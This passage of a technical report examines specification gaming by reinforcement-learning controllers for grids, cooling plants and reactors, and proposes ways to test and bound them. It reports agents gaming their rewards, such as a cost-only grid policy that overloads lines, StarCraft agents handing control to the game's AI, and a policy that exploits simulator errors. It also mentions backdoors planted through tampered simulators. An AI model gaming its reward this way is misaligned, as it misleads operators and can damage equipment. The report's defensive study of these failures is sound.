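- The production and demand data are realistic but synthetic, and the grids have at most 118 substations. Lerousseau puts the French grid at more than 6,500 nodes.

### Competition rules that affect gaming

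In the second 2020 competition, teams could train on any reward they liked, but the organisers ranked them on a fixed scale based on accumulated operating cost. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching an agent that did nothing scored 0, and completing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for reducing operating costs further. Accumulated cost alone could favour a grid that shut down early, so giving an immediate blackout the lowest score removed that incentive.

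The winning team, from Baidu, trained its policy on a simple reward, how long the grid survived. No team earned any of the 20 points for lower costs.

Marot and colleagues describe one strategy that a real operator might question, though none that the organisers judged unrealistic. After the opponent cut a major line, the winning agent made 20 changes across seven substations in four hours, some in sequences too complex for people to plan easily. They call this superhuman, but add that the agent later failed after an attack that a person could probably have handled.

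On a real grid, the equipment would have to withstand that much switching. Marchesini and colleagues note that experts disagree about how often operators can switch a component without wearing it out, and Marot and colleagues do not mention wear in their description of the competition's scoring. The strategy could be a valuable discovery or, like the fusion controller's use of its coils, a success that puts uncounted strain on the equipment.

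The 2021 competition let agents raise an alarm to ask for human help, and gave credit for an alarm shortly before a blackout. An agent with unlimited alarms could have collected that credit by raising them constantly, so the organisers gave each agent a limited budget. Van der Sar and colleagues report no agent that tried this, so the evidence grade is "anticipated only".

### When an immediate blackout scores better

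As in the cooling simulators, a reward that is negative at every step can make an early end pay, which on a grid means a blackout. Suppose that each five-minute step costs 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. A day has 288 steps, so running the grid all day costs

$$\sum_{t=0}^{287} 0.99^t = \frac{1-0.99^{288}}{1-0.99} \approx 94.5$$

If a blackout at the first step ends the episode with a single penalty $B$, it scores better than a full day of service when $B$ is below about 94.

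A slightly larger penalty can still mislead the training. A blackout after $k$ steps costs

$$100 - 0.99^k\,(100 - B)$$

With $B = 97$, a full day without a blackout has the lowest cost, 94.5. An immediate blackout costs 97, and a blackout at noon costs 99.3. Until the policy can last the whole day, each extra hour of service lowers its score, so training may never produce a policy that lasts that long. When $B$ is above 100, a later blackout always costs less than an earlier one.

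Lerousseau's simulator had a reward of this kind. One term subtracted the squared ratio of current to thermal limit for each line. This term is negative whenever power flows, even if no line is overloaded. In the four-substation example, one normal step scored −2.468. At that rate and with the same discount, a day would lose about 233 points, so the blackout penalty would have to be larger than that. Lerousseau left the penalty to be tuned later.

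A penalty that works on a small grid may be far too low on a large one. On the 186-line grid for which Lerousseau designed the simulator, a controller would lose 46.5 points per step, or about 4,400 per day, with lines running at half their limits. Lerousseau trained no agent, so this flaw is only anticipated.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues warn explicitly that an agent might learn to crash the grid early to avoid further negative rewards. They therefore designed a reward that is mostly positive. If $G$ is total generation, $L$ is total load and $M$ is the price of electricity, the reward for a normal step is

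$$r = \frac{MG - M(G-L)}{MG} = \frac{L}{G}$$

The price cancels out, so the reward at each step is the share of generated power that reaches customers. If 97% arrives, each step earns 0.97, and an immediate blackout loses the controller about 92 points over a day.

The graph-based agents trained with an opponent learned to complete all 20 test scenarios, while an agent that did nothing completed only three. The experiments compared ways of describing the grid to the agent, with and without an opponent, but none used a mostly negative reward. The evidence grade for a deliberate early blackout is therefore also "anticipated only".

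A reward that has worked well on one grid can favour a blackout on another with higher losses. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the winner of the first 2020 competition used $L/G - 0.9$ for a normal step and −1 for a blackout. The normal-step reward is positive as long as the grid loses less than 10% of its power. If the grid lost 12%, each step would score −0.02 and a full day about −1.9, which is worse than the score for a blackout. Losses on high-voltage grids are usually only a few per cent.

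A policy that exploited such a reward might be hard to recognise because it would not need to act drastically. On van der Sar and colleagues' 14-substation grid, doing nothing led to a blackout after 21% of the episode on average, even without an opponent. An under-trained policy could fail just as early, so a reviewer would again need to score a rule-based controller on the same reward to tell the two apart.

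### Load shedding that costs less than generation

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. If a reward function penalizes unmet demand less than generating the power to meet it, the highest-scoring policy is to cut customers off even when enough power is available.

Suppose demand is 430 MW, cheap power stations can supply 400 MW, and the remaining 30 MW would have to come from a plant that costs £250 per MWh. If the reward prices shed load at £100 per MWh, cutting off 30 MW saves £4,500 an hour. The policy gains from shedding load because this price is lower than the cost of the extra plant, even though it is higher than the cost of most generation and so may look reasonable. Start-up costs can make that plant even more expensive.

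A mistake with units could have the same effect. One megawatt for five minutes is a twelfth of a megawatt-hour. If the code charges the full hourly price of generation at every five-minute step, but charges for shed load correctly, a plant that costs £80 per megawatt-hour appears to cost £960. A policy would then shed load even if the penalty for doing so were £900 per megawatt-hour.

These examples are constructed, and Grid2Op does not allow this trade. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues explain that it has no separate penalty for lost load, because any unmet demand ends the episode. The blackout penalty and the forfeited rewards then act as the deterrent, and they can be too small in the way just described. Where a simulator does allow load shedding, constraining the controller to shed load only with an operator's approval would be safer than relying on a penalty.

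### Power flows with no solution

After each command, the simulator solves a set of nonlinear equations to find the new flows and voltages. Sometimes the calculation fails to converge on a solution. The commanded state may be physically impossible, or the numerical method may have failed on a state that a real grid could sustain.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues give a reward of 0 for any action that causes a solver error. Because their reward is otherwise positive, the agent loses reward by causing one. If a designer combined the same rule with a penalty of 1 per step, the error would score better than any normal step, much like a crash in the simulated data centre described earlier. No source here reports a grid policy that exploited solver errors, so this problem is only anticipated.

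Some simulators avoid the problem with a simpler calculation called the DC approximation. Lerousseau explains that it assumes lines lose no power and voltages stay near their normal values, which makes the equations linear and quick to solve. But it can return an ordinary-looking result for a state in which real voltages would collapse. A policy trained on it would get no signal of the collapse, so this is a potential simulator flaw. A reviewer can check for it by recalculating the effects of the policy's most unusual commands with the full equations.

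### Evidence that the choice of reward matters little

Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO agents on six rewards and found little difference in how long the agents kept the grid running. Without an opponent, the agents survived between 84% and 89% of the time steps. A reward that gave 1 point per step survived worked as well as more elaborate ones based on line loads or energy losses.

This is good evidence that small changes to a sensible reward don't usually cause trouble. It does not test the early-blackout incentive, because all six rewards are normally positive while the grid is running safely. The agents also acted only when a line reached 95% of its limit, and a separate fixed rule reconnected lines. These rules left less room for a reward to change the agents' behaviour.

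Survival also depends on how the agents are trained. Agents trained with different settings against an opponent, then tested without one, survived between 45% and 74% of the time steps. The worst agent's reward included a 500-point bonus for finishing and a 300-point penalty for a blackout. Van der Sar and colleagues measured survival and overloads, but an agent could do well on both while wearing out switches.

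### What the benchmarks measure

*RL2Grid* is a set of standard tasks, built on Grid2Op with the help of grid operators, in which a survival score of 1 means keeping the grid running for a month. In its redispatch tasks, SAC scored 0.01 on the smallest grid and PPO scored 0.17. The reward in these tasks adds points for survival but subtracts points for overloads and redispatch costs, so it can become negative. An agent might therefore get a higher total reward by letting the grid black out early, but poor training would also explain the low scores, and Marchesini and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of the tasks.

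The benchmark also has versions with explicit constraints. One constraint forbids unmet demand and isolated parts of the grid. Another limits the total number of line overloads and automatic disconnections over an episode. Marchesini and colleagues trained a version of PPO that subtracts a penalty for violations and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. On the smallest grid, the constrained agents did worse at keeping the grid running and broke the overload limits more severely than the unconstrained ones. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn.

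The results do not fit well with the idea that a limit on total overloads encouraged agents to cause early blackouts. Such a limit could do so in principle, since shorter episodes leave less time for violations to accumulate, but agents that were ending episodes to avoid penalties should have accumulated fewer violations.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, had more success with a similar method in a different simulator. Their agent decides which of 54 generators to run over a day, and at what output. The reward is minus the operating cost. The benchmark records overloaded lines and shortages of reserve capacity separately, so training on the reward alone does not penalize a policy for causing them.

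| | PPO, cost only | PPO with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost per day | £1.58 million | £3.50 million |
| Line overload rate | 36% | 6% |
| Reserve shortfall rate | 7% | 0% |
| Overload rate with line limits cut by 15% | 49% | 16% |
| Overload rate with demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

The cost-only policy is an example of specification gaming through a reward flaw, with an evidence grade of "seen in simulation". The result is unsurprising because the benchmark's designers deliberately left the limits out of the reward to measure the effect. On a real grid, overloads this frequent would damage or trip lines. The penalties removed most of the violations but more than doubled the cost, and the policy was still not safe enough to run unsupervised.

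A simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first, keeps a 5% reserve and ignores line limits cost £2.89 million a day. The cost-only policy cost 45% less, and skipping the reserve can't explain a saving that large. The policy may have chosen better combinations of generators, since the cheapest-first rule does not always account for the cost of starting them and keeping them on.

Another possibility is a simulator flaw. The program that divides output among the generators runs a fixed number of calculation steps to save time. If the generators that the policy has switched on cannot meet demand within the line limits, no valid solution exists, but the program still returns a result, and its cost may be too low. Pan, Liu and colleagues do not report such an error. A reviewer could test for it by recalculating the cheapest hours with a conventional solver and checking that generation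 matches demand.

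## Where a dangerous command would come from

When a policy games its specification, the dangerous command is one that scored well in training. The policy sends it through the same channel as every other command, and nothing in the software marks it as unusual. The known cases suggest four flaws that can make such a command score well: an unwritten constraint, a wrongly weighted trade-off, a simulator error, and an incentive to end the episode.

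### Four origins

| Origin | Example of the flaw | Command | What an operator sees | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten constraint | The reward omits mechanical strain | Use coils meant for another purpose | Every target met | Seen on equipment (fusion) |
| Mispriced trade-off | Overloaded lines cost nothing | Run the cheapest generators, whatever the line limits | Lower costs and overload alarms | Seen in simulation (power grid) |
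| Simulator error | The simulated condenser can reject unlimited heat | Cut the condenser water to a tenth | An odd command, and savings that never arrive | Anticipated only (chiller) |
| Episode-ending incentive | Every step has a negative reward | Anything that causes a quick shutdown | A trip or blackout soon after handover | Anticipated only (power grid) |

An unwritten constraint and a badly weighted trade-off can look alike, since leaving a requirement out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. The grid case counts as a trade-off here because its designers knew about the line limits and deliberately gave them no weight. The distinction affects how a reviewer can find the flaw. Anyone can compare two written weights, such as those on power use and temperature in building control, but finding a requirement that nobody wrote down takes someone who knows the machine.

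A real plant has no episodes, so the incentive to end them disappears. But the policy would still send the commands it learned in training, and an operator might mistake the resulting shutdown for ordinary bad control. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) avoided the incentive in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* by giving a positive reward for every normal step and zero for a blackout.

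A policy might also gain reward by handing over control. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to win small battles in StarCraft II that left the area where the training software controlled them. The game's own fairly competent AI then took over, and the agents collected the reward for its victories. A plant policy could do something similar if breaking a limit returned control to the old rules while the reward kept accumulating. Nobody has reported this from a plant, and the only result might be that the learned controller hardly ever runs.

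The StarCraft team changed the environment's boundary rules to keep the built-in AI from taking over, so Dharna and colleagues count the case as a flaw in the environment. If the team had penalised the handover instead, Dharna and colleagues would have counted it as a flaw in the reward. Some plant cases will also fit more than one row of the table.

### A reactor that runs away on a permitted command

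A constructed example shows how a simulator error can make a small, permitted command dangerous. At 350 K (77 °C), a reactor releases 500 kW of heat, and the release doubles with every 10 K of warming. Its cooling system removes 10 kW for each kelvin above 300 K. At temperature $T$, the two heat flows in kilowatts are

$$Q_{\text{released}} = 500 \times 2^{(T-350)/10} \qquad Q_{\text{removed}} = 10\,(T-300)$$

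At 350 K the reaction releases 500 kW of heat and the cooling removes all of it, so the temperature holds steady. At 351 K the reaction releases 536 kW and the cooling removes only 510 kW, so a small rise in temperature leads to a further rise. A controller therefore has to keep adjusting the cooling.

Suppose the policy may change the cooling by up to 10%, and cuts it by the full 10% at 350 K. The cooling now removes 450 kW, which leaves 50 kW to heat the reactor.

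| Temperature | Heat released | Heat removed after the cut | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 500 kW | 450 kW | 50 kW |
| 355 K | 707 kW | 495 kW | 212 kW |
| 360 K | 1,000 kW | 540 kW | 460 kW |
| 370 K | 2,000 kW | 630 kW | 1,370 kW |

If warming the contents by one kelvin takes 20 MJ, the temperature rises by only about 0.15 K in the first minute. It reaches 355 K after about 16 minutes. The next 5 K take about 5 minutes, and the 10 K after that take about 4.

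Undoing the command soon stops working. At 355 K, normal cooling would remove 550 kW, well short of the 707 kW released. If operators can raise the cooling to 20% above normal, they can still stop the rise until the reactor is between 353 and 354 K, about 13 minutes after the cut. A high-temperature alarm at 360 K would sound some eight minutes too late for cooling alone to help. (A real reaction would slow down as it used up its raw material, but the pressure might burst the vessel first.)

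Now suppose the simulator clips the temperature at 355 K, perhaps because its data on the chemicals stop there. After the same cut, the simulated reactor warms to 355 K and stays there, and the simulator discards the surplus 212 kW. The reactor appears stable, the reaction runs 41% faster than at 350 K, and the cooling system does less work. A policy rewarded for output and low cooling costs will learn to make the cut.

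### The objection that simulator exploits just fail

A real plant does not share the simulator's errors, so a policy that exploits one might be expected to do nothing worse there than perform badly. An experiment in Dharna and colleagues' collection supports this. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the shooting game Doom. The controller found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, and even extinguished fireballs that were starting to form. Moving in these ways does not have that effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a policy will look good in the model but fail in the actual environment.

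A player who fails in Doom loses a life, but on a plant the equipment has already carried out the command by the time the failure becomes apparent. If a chiller received too little condenser water, its own protection would probably shut it down and an operator could restart it, but the reactor would have a runaway reaction.

A policy that keeps learning on the plant might correct itself. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) proposes training on a model first and then continuing on the real process, so that the policy adapts to the differences between them. This could work well for mistakes that can be repeated without much harm. But a policy has to make a mistake to learn from it, and a single mistake may be enough to destroy the reactor. Further learning also doesn't fix a flaw in the reward, because exploiting the flaw earns reward on the real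 plant too.

The objection may well be right about most simulator exploits, though nobody has counted them. No known exploit has damaged industrial equipment. That could be because exploits fail harmlessly, because developers catch them first, or because too few of these controllers have reached real plants for damage to have happened yet. The useful question for a reviewer is which commands would do lasting harm if the simulator predicted their effects wrongly.

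### What the plant's records would show

A gamed command would probably look routine. The controller would be authorised to send it, its value would be within range, it would be repeated whenever the same conditions recurred, and there would be no sign of intrusion. This inference is based mainly on how engineers connect these controllers, because there are hardly any incidents to check it against. The fusion case partly supports it, because the team had given the policy control of the coils it misused, but Riedmiller does not say how large the commands were or how often they recurred.

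A policy's commands are authorised, but the log may not show that they came from the policy. If the building management system passes on each setpoint under its own name, an investigator cannot tell a learned command from a fixed rule. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, advises plants to log an AI system's decisions under a separate identity. It also urges caution with systems that control equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

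Commands stay within range only if someone has set a range and software enforces it. Even then, the policy itself may output commands outside the range. In the digester study, the outer limits changed most of the learned policy's commands, so a log of the final commands would not have shown what the policy originally output. A command within range can also be unsafe, as the reactor's permitted 10% cut shows.

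A fixed policy with no randomness gives the same command for the same readings, so an investigator can expect a copy of the policy to reproduce a dangerous command when given the logged readings. Repetition is harder to observe during operation, because a set of 50 readings rarely recurs exactly and some flaws may matter only in a heatwave.

The absence of any sign of intrusion is the weakest evidence against an attack, because an intruder with stolen credentials would also send commands that look authorised. An attacker might also never touch the plant. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviour in policies by tampering with the simulator's dynamics, without changing or observing the rewards. The behaviour carried over to real robotic hardware. An investigator who traces a bad command to a simulator error may still have to find out whether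 the error was an accident.

### Rival explanations for the same command

Suppose the reactor's log shows a 10% cut in cooling at 2 p.m. Specification gaming is one of at least five possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Does a stored copy of the policy reproduce the command? | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Correct readings, and a higher reward in training than for a safe command |
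| Intruder | No | The plant received a command that the policy never sent |
| Falsified sensor data | Yes | The readings disagree with independent instruments |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Yes | Correct readings, but outside what the policy met in training |
| Engineering error | It varies | For example, the policy asked for more cooling and a reversed signal closed the valve |

The stored copy of the policy has to come from outside the plant's network, because an intruder could have replaced the one in use. Comparing instruments can reveal a wrong reading but not whether someone falsified it, since a failed sensor would produce the same mismatch. CISA suggests that operators learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses.

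Unfamiliar conditions are the hardest cause to distinguish from gaming, because a policy that exploits a simulator error may also take the plant somewhere it has never been. A gaming policy, however, has visited those conditions in the simulator and earned a high reward there, so an investigator needs the simulator and the training records as well as the plant's own history. Learned grid controllers can also fail badly when someone attacks the grid itself. Pan, Lee and colleagues report that such attacks reduced the performance of competition-winning agents by more than 90%.

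Engineering error has the longest record. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from the British workplace-safety regulator, examines why conventional control systems fail. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary causes of its 34 incidents were:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
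| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The sample is small, and HSE has not changed its analysis since the first edition in 1995, so the analysis is not direct evidence about learned controllers. It is still a reason to look at specification first, because a reward is a specification, and specification gaming is in that sense a kind of engineering error. A gap in a conventional specification causes trouble when the plant happens to reach it, whereas training steers a policy towards any gap that raises the reward. The 20% for later changes also matters, because retraining a policy on new data is a change after commissioning.

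Current guidance could lead an investigator to overlook a flawed reward. CISA lists ten kinds of risk from AI in industrial plants, including tampering, poor data and drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. The list does not include flawed rewards, although CISA says it is not exhaustive.

### Working back from the worst outcome

Finding every flaw in a reward or a simulator is impractical, so a method that works without doing so is useful. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed one for a different threat. Its method, consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), is meant to protect utilities against sabotage through their computer systems (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*). The laboratory starts from the premise that a skilled and determined attacker can and will get into the network. *CCE Phase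 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) goes further and has the analysts assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the process and has ample resources.

The method has four phases:

1. **Consequence prioritisation.** The team lists physical events that would cripple the organisation, drops those that nobody could cause through a computer, and ranks the rest by impact.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** Starting from the equipment that would have to misbehave, the team works back through controllers, networks, suppliers and procedures. It looks for "unverified trust", meaning places where one part of the system relies on another without checking it.
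3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team works out plausible ways to cause each event and looks for choke points, the steps that many of them share.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** A protection makes the event impossible to cause by computer alone. A mitigation only helps people to detect it, respond or recover.

For the ranking, Freeman and colleagues give each event a score $s_i$ of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as safety, duration and cost. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$, typically from 1 to 3, and the severity is a percentage of the maximum:

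$$\text{severity} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i}{5\sum_i w_i}$$

Their worked example is an accident at a new power plant. A power interruption knocked out the control system, two backup oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine lost its lubricating oil as it slowed down. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. The event scored 38 of a possible 70 points, or 54%. No attacker was involved, but an attack would have been scored by the same method.

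Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank that a computer-controlled pump could overfill. A separate float switch in the tank protects against this by cutting the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. The switch works whether the bad command came from an intruder, a learned policy or a programming mistake. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* likewise favours engineering changes that predictably limit or eliminate a consequence.

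### Treating the policy as the adversary

A reviewer can apply the same four phases to a learned controller by treating the policy as the attacker. The assumption of access already holds, because the owner has given the policy the right to send commands. Unlike an intruder, the policy can usually send only the commands in its action space, and it cannot switch off alarms or rewrite a safety system unless someone has connected it to them.

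For the reactor, the worst outcome is a burst vessel. The team works back from the vessel to the cooling valve, where the unverified trust is that the valve accepts any command within 10% of normal, whatever the temperature. The team then looks for permitted commands that lead to a burst, and finds that a single cut at 350 K is enough. A mechanical stop that keeps the valve from closing below its normal position could protect against this. The team can reach this result without knowing about the clipped temperature, the reward or anything else about how the policy was trained.

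The main argument for the adversary framing is that it bounds the harm without requiring anyone to decide whether the policy is "trying" to do anything or to predict which loophole it will find. The bound still holds after retraining if the new policy has the same commands available. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) is a precedent. It filters out a learning controller's commands if the plant could not recover from them, and substitutes commands from a trusted baseline controller.

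The main argument against guarding the reactor from every harmful combination of commands is that a policy does not search for the worst outcome. An attacker might combine several rare failures to burst the vessel, but a policy will do so only if training happened to reward the steps that lead there. Blocking every such combination may therefore give up savings to prevent behavior that no policy would learn. The mechanical stop, for instance, never lets the policy reduce the cooling, even at 330 K, when the reaction releases only 125 kW and the cooling would still remove 270 kW after a 10% cut. A limit that applied only when the reactor was hot would allow that saving, but it would depend on a temperature sensor. Freeman and colleagues recommend a thorough cost-benefit review of any such change, partly because a new protection can introduce new risks.

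The method can also miss slow damage. It is meant to triage catastrophic events, so a policy that wears out a compressor or leaves one bedroom cold would score too low to get past the first phase. Most of the cases on record are closer to these harms than to a burst vessel. One of Freeman and colleagues' criteria partly corrects for this by giving more points to an event that affects many systems at once. For example, a vendor that installs the same policy in 50 buildings could wear out 50 compressors in the same season.

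Treating the controller as an adversary is therefore worth the effort where a permitted command could cause irreversible damage, as in the reactor. For a chiller that trips and restarts, or a room that gets too warm, correcting the weights in the reward and monitoring the real metrics will usually take less work.

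## Testing a policy before it is connected

A reviewer can find many flaws in a reward or a simulator before the policy sends its first real command. The easiest tests to run need only a simulator, so they come first. Later tests need the plant's records or its live sensor readings, and the last one needs the plant itself.

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the intended objectives separately from the reward | A reward that rises while real performance falls | Requirements that nobody thought to log |
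| 2. Run scripted policies at the extremes | A reward that favours switching everything off or ending the episode | Exploits that need an unusual sequence of commands |
| 3. Check mass and energy balances | Heat or material that appears or vanishes | Results that balance but that no real machine could produce |
| 4. Change the solver, time step and episode length | Gains from numerical error or from the end of the episode | Wrong equations, solved correctly |
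| 5. Rerun the policy in a second simulator | Errors found only in the first simulator | Errors that both simulators share |
| 6. Compare its choices with the existing controller's | Commands that are unusual for this plant | Whether an unusual command is better or worse |
| 7. Run it in shadow mode | Bad commands in response to real sensor readings | The effects of those commands |
| 8. Give it limited authority | Equipment that responds differently from the simulation | Slow damage, and conditions that do not occur during the trial |

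Different teams have used most of these tests, but this report combined them into a sequence, and nobody has measured what share of flaws the sequence would find.

### Tests that need only the simulator

A log of the intended objectives is useful only if it covers more than the reward does. In the fusion case, the plasma was stable and the reward had no term for strain. Even without a strain gauge, comparing each coil's current with its usual range would probably have shown that the policy was using coils for an unusual job. For a cooling plant, the log might include how often each machine starts, how far each valve moves, and the temperature of the worst room as well as the average. Maintenance staff can help choose what to log because they know which parts tend to fail.

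For the second test, an engineer writes a few crude policies by hand: everything off, everything at full power, each setpoint at its lowest and highest value, rapid switching, and whatever ends the episode soonest. The engineer then scores these policies and the existing controls with the training reward. If a crude policy outscores the existing controls, the reward or the simulator probably favours something the owner does not want.

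Ali and colleagues avoided one such flaw in the hotel controller's reward. They gave no credit for using less energy than a target, because the controller could then have earned reward by closing a valve while the rooms became uncomfortable. The rest of the formula still needs checking. For the air-handling units, discomfort subtracts at most 0.4 points per step, however hot the room gets, while energy use above the target subtracts 1.5 points for each unit on the reward's energy scale. A closed valve would therefore score better whenever normal cooling exceeded the target by more than about 0.27 units. The hotel's records would show how often that happens.

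Testing combinations of extremes takes longer than testing each extreme alone. Twelve commands, each at its lowest or highest value, give 4,096 combinations. Chervonyi and colleagues' simulator takes 48 minutes to simulate one day, so one computer would need over four months to run all the combinations for one simulated day each. Testing the 24 extremes one at a time would take less than a day.

In the clipped reactor simulator from the previous section, a script that holds the cooling at 10% below normal would beat the existing controls, because the reactor produces more while using less cooling. That should make an engineer suspicious, and an energy balance would locate the error. At 355 K, the log would record 212 kW more heat released than removed, but the temperature would stay constant. Over an hour, that much heat should warm the contents by about 38 K.

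The corresponding check for a chiller is

$$Q_{\text{condenser}} = Q_{\text{evaporator}} + W_{\text{compressor}}$$

If the chilled water delivers 1,000 kW of heat and the compressor draws 200 kW, the condenser water has to carry away about 1,200 kW. But the chiller model that heated its condenser water to 90 °C would pass this energy-balance check, since it put all the heat into the water. The reviewer also has to compare temperatures, flows and pressures with what the equipment can reach.

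A genuine saving should barely change when the simulation is rerun with a different solver or half the time step. Suppose a simulator checks a pressure limit only at the end of each five-minute step. A policy could open a valve, let the pressure spike and bring it back within the limit before the next check. The spike would show up with 30-second steps.

A longer episode can reveal that a policy causes problems that appear only after its training episodes would have ended. If a policy trained on 50-minute episodes has been using up stored cold, a full-day run will show the water warming after the first 50 minutes. The reviewer should first run the same policy without retraining, because retraining on longer episodes might remove the behaviour before the reviewer sees it.

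### Running the policy in a second simulator

A policy can exploit a simulator that looks accurate. In *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Guo, Fu and colleagues used a detailed physics model of a one-room building in place of a real building. They trained policies in simpler models fitted to data from the detailed model, then ran the policies in the detailed model. Every 15 minutes the policy set a fan speed, and the reward penalised energy cost, temperature error and abrupt changes.

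One fitted model used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Its typical error on a test day was only 0.94 °C, but it underestimated temperatures when the fan ran slowly. The policy therefore tended to slow the fan. The room stayed below its upper limit in the fitted model but became very hot in the detailed model.

This is specification gaming through a simulator flaw, and its evidence grade is "seen in simulation". Guo, Fu and colleagues do not call it gaming or say how many training runs ended this way.

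They then increased the data for the LightGBM model and a neural network from one month to three. They fitted a third model, based on simple physics, to one week of data. They trained policies with six random seeds. The table gives the models' errors under random fan speeds and the policies' rewards in the detailed model. Less negative rewards are better.

| Where the policy trained | Average error | Largest error | Best reward | Average reward |
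|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physics model | 2.2 °C | 5.7 °C | −638 | −754 |
| LightGBM model | 1.6 °C | 14.7 °C | −582 | −1,747 |
| Neural network | 2.6 °C | 25.4 °C | −638 | −1,378 |
| Detailed model itself | None | None | −526 | −557 |

The rule-based controller scored −747. Of the three simpler models, LightGBM had the smallest average error and produced the best single policy, but it had by far the worst average reward. Guo, Fu and colleagues suspect that large errors at particular fan speeds made the results unstable. A reviewer should therefore ask for a simulator's largest error across each command's full range, and for results from several training runs.

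The second simulator also has to be independent of the first. EnergyPlus and another widely used library share the chiller model that Guo and Barooah tested, so moving a policy from one to the other would not expose that error.

### How accurate a building simulator has to be

*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, reports a more encouraging result. Researchers trained policies in four EnergyPlus models of the same test house. The models had different insulation and air leakage, and their rates of heat loss differed by roughly 30%. The policies learned different strategies, but all kept the real house within 1 °C of its setpoint.

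An earlier study from the same university had a worse outcome. Kerr and Howard, in *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained policies in four simplified models of a commercial building and tested them in a detailed simulation. Only the policy from the most complex of the four learned a suitable strategy, and even it let the temperature vary more than intended. The others left the building consistently too hot or too cold because their models represented its thermal mass poorly. (Thermal mass is the capacity of walls, floors and contents to store heat.)

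The type of error may explain the difference. A policy that reads the room temperature can make up for extra heat loss by heating more, but it may not cope with a building that responds much faster or slower than expected. The size of the error matters too, since the real house in the 2025 study also had more thermal mass than the models assumed.

The Columbia result is less reassuring about gaming. The researchers tested how well the policies held a temperature, and a policy gains little on that task by finding conditions in which the model underestimates energy use. A policy rewarded for saving energy, or for shifting its use to cheaper hours, can score higher by exploiting such errors. The researchers say that accuracy may matter more for tasks like these.

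### Shadow mode and limited authority

The sixth test compares the policy's commands with the existing controller's and needs only recorded data. Ali and colleagues measure how far the policy's valve position is from the recorded one. If the difference is at least five percentage points, they check whether it makes physical sense, as a wider opening does when a room is too warm. Reviewers can use large differences to decide where to look, but a policy that copied the old controls would produce no differences.

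Shadow mode, the seventh test, adds live sensor readings. Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, ran pairs of policies in shadow mode in a test building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Two policies that differed only in their random seed produced supply air temperature setpoints that were an average of 4.3 °C apart. Another pair differed in whether the fan's power use in the training data was well calibrated. Their setpoints were 3.9 °C apart, even though the fan typically accounted for only 8.5% of the building's load.

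The team's most expensive problem was that their real battery, unlike the simulated one, did not charge and discharge at exactly the rate the policy requested. Shadow mode could not have revealed this. When the policy took control, a day's energy cost more than twice as much with the real battery as with the simulated one. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, a 2025 field study of home heating and cooling, also lists the mismatch between commands and what the equipment did among its main difficulties.

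A policy in shadow mode is also never tested in the conditions its own commands would create, because the existing controls keep the plant in familiar conditions. Ali and colleagues concluded from a sixty-day replay of records that their policy was fit to take control, but that only an active pilot could show whether it outperformed the existing controls. Their software can move a unit from shadow to active mode after as little as five hours if it predicts violations less than 40% of the time. Five hours is too short to include both a hot afternoon and a cold night. The unit must also have "live" status before the software can change its valve.

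In the last test, the policy controls a few commands within narrow limits. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at the same Berkeley facility, in an office with heated mannequins instead of people. During working hours, the policy could choose only between two settings for the outdoor-air damper and between two chilled-water temperatures, 6.7 and 10 °C. On mild days it used 16.8% less energy than the rule-based controller.

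The policy ran for nine days, only two of which were hot. On one of the hot days it kept the chilled water at 10 °C although the room was overheating, until a separate safety algorithm lowered the temperature an hour later. The reward penalised one degree of overheating about ten times as much as the most energy the system normally used in a step, so a weak penalty for overheating cannot explain the mistake. Guo, Ham and colleagues suggest instead that training included too few hot days, that the simulator rarely produced the conditions of that afternoon, and that training was unstable. The policy made this mistake even though it had only four possible commands, and a trial confined to mild weather would not have revealed it.

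### The BCOOLER trials

Luo and colleagues deployed their system, BCOOLER, at two real plants without using a simulator. DeepMind and Google developed it with Trane and tested it at a university's chiller plant and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The team first trained it on less than a year of records from the existing controls and retrained it daily once it was running.

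Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 candidate commands that met the 59 action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on the 24 observation constraints. For an upper limit $u$, BCOOLER kept a candidate only if

$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u$$

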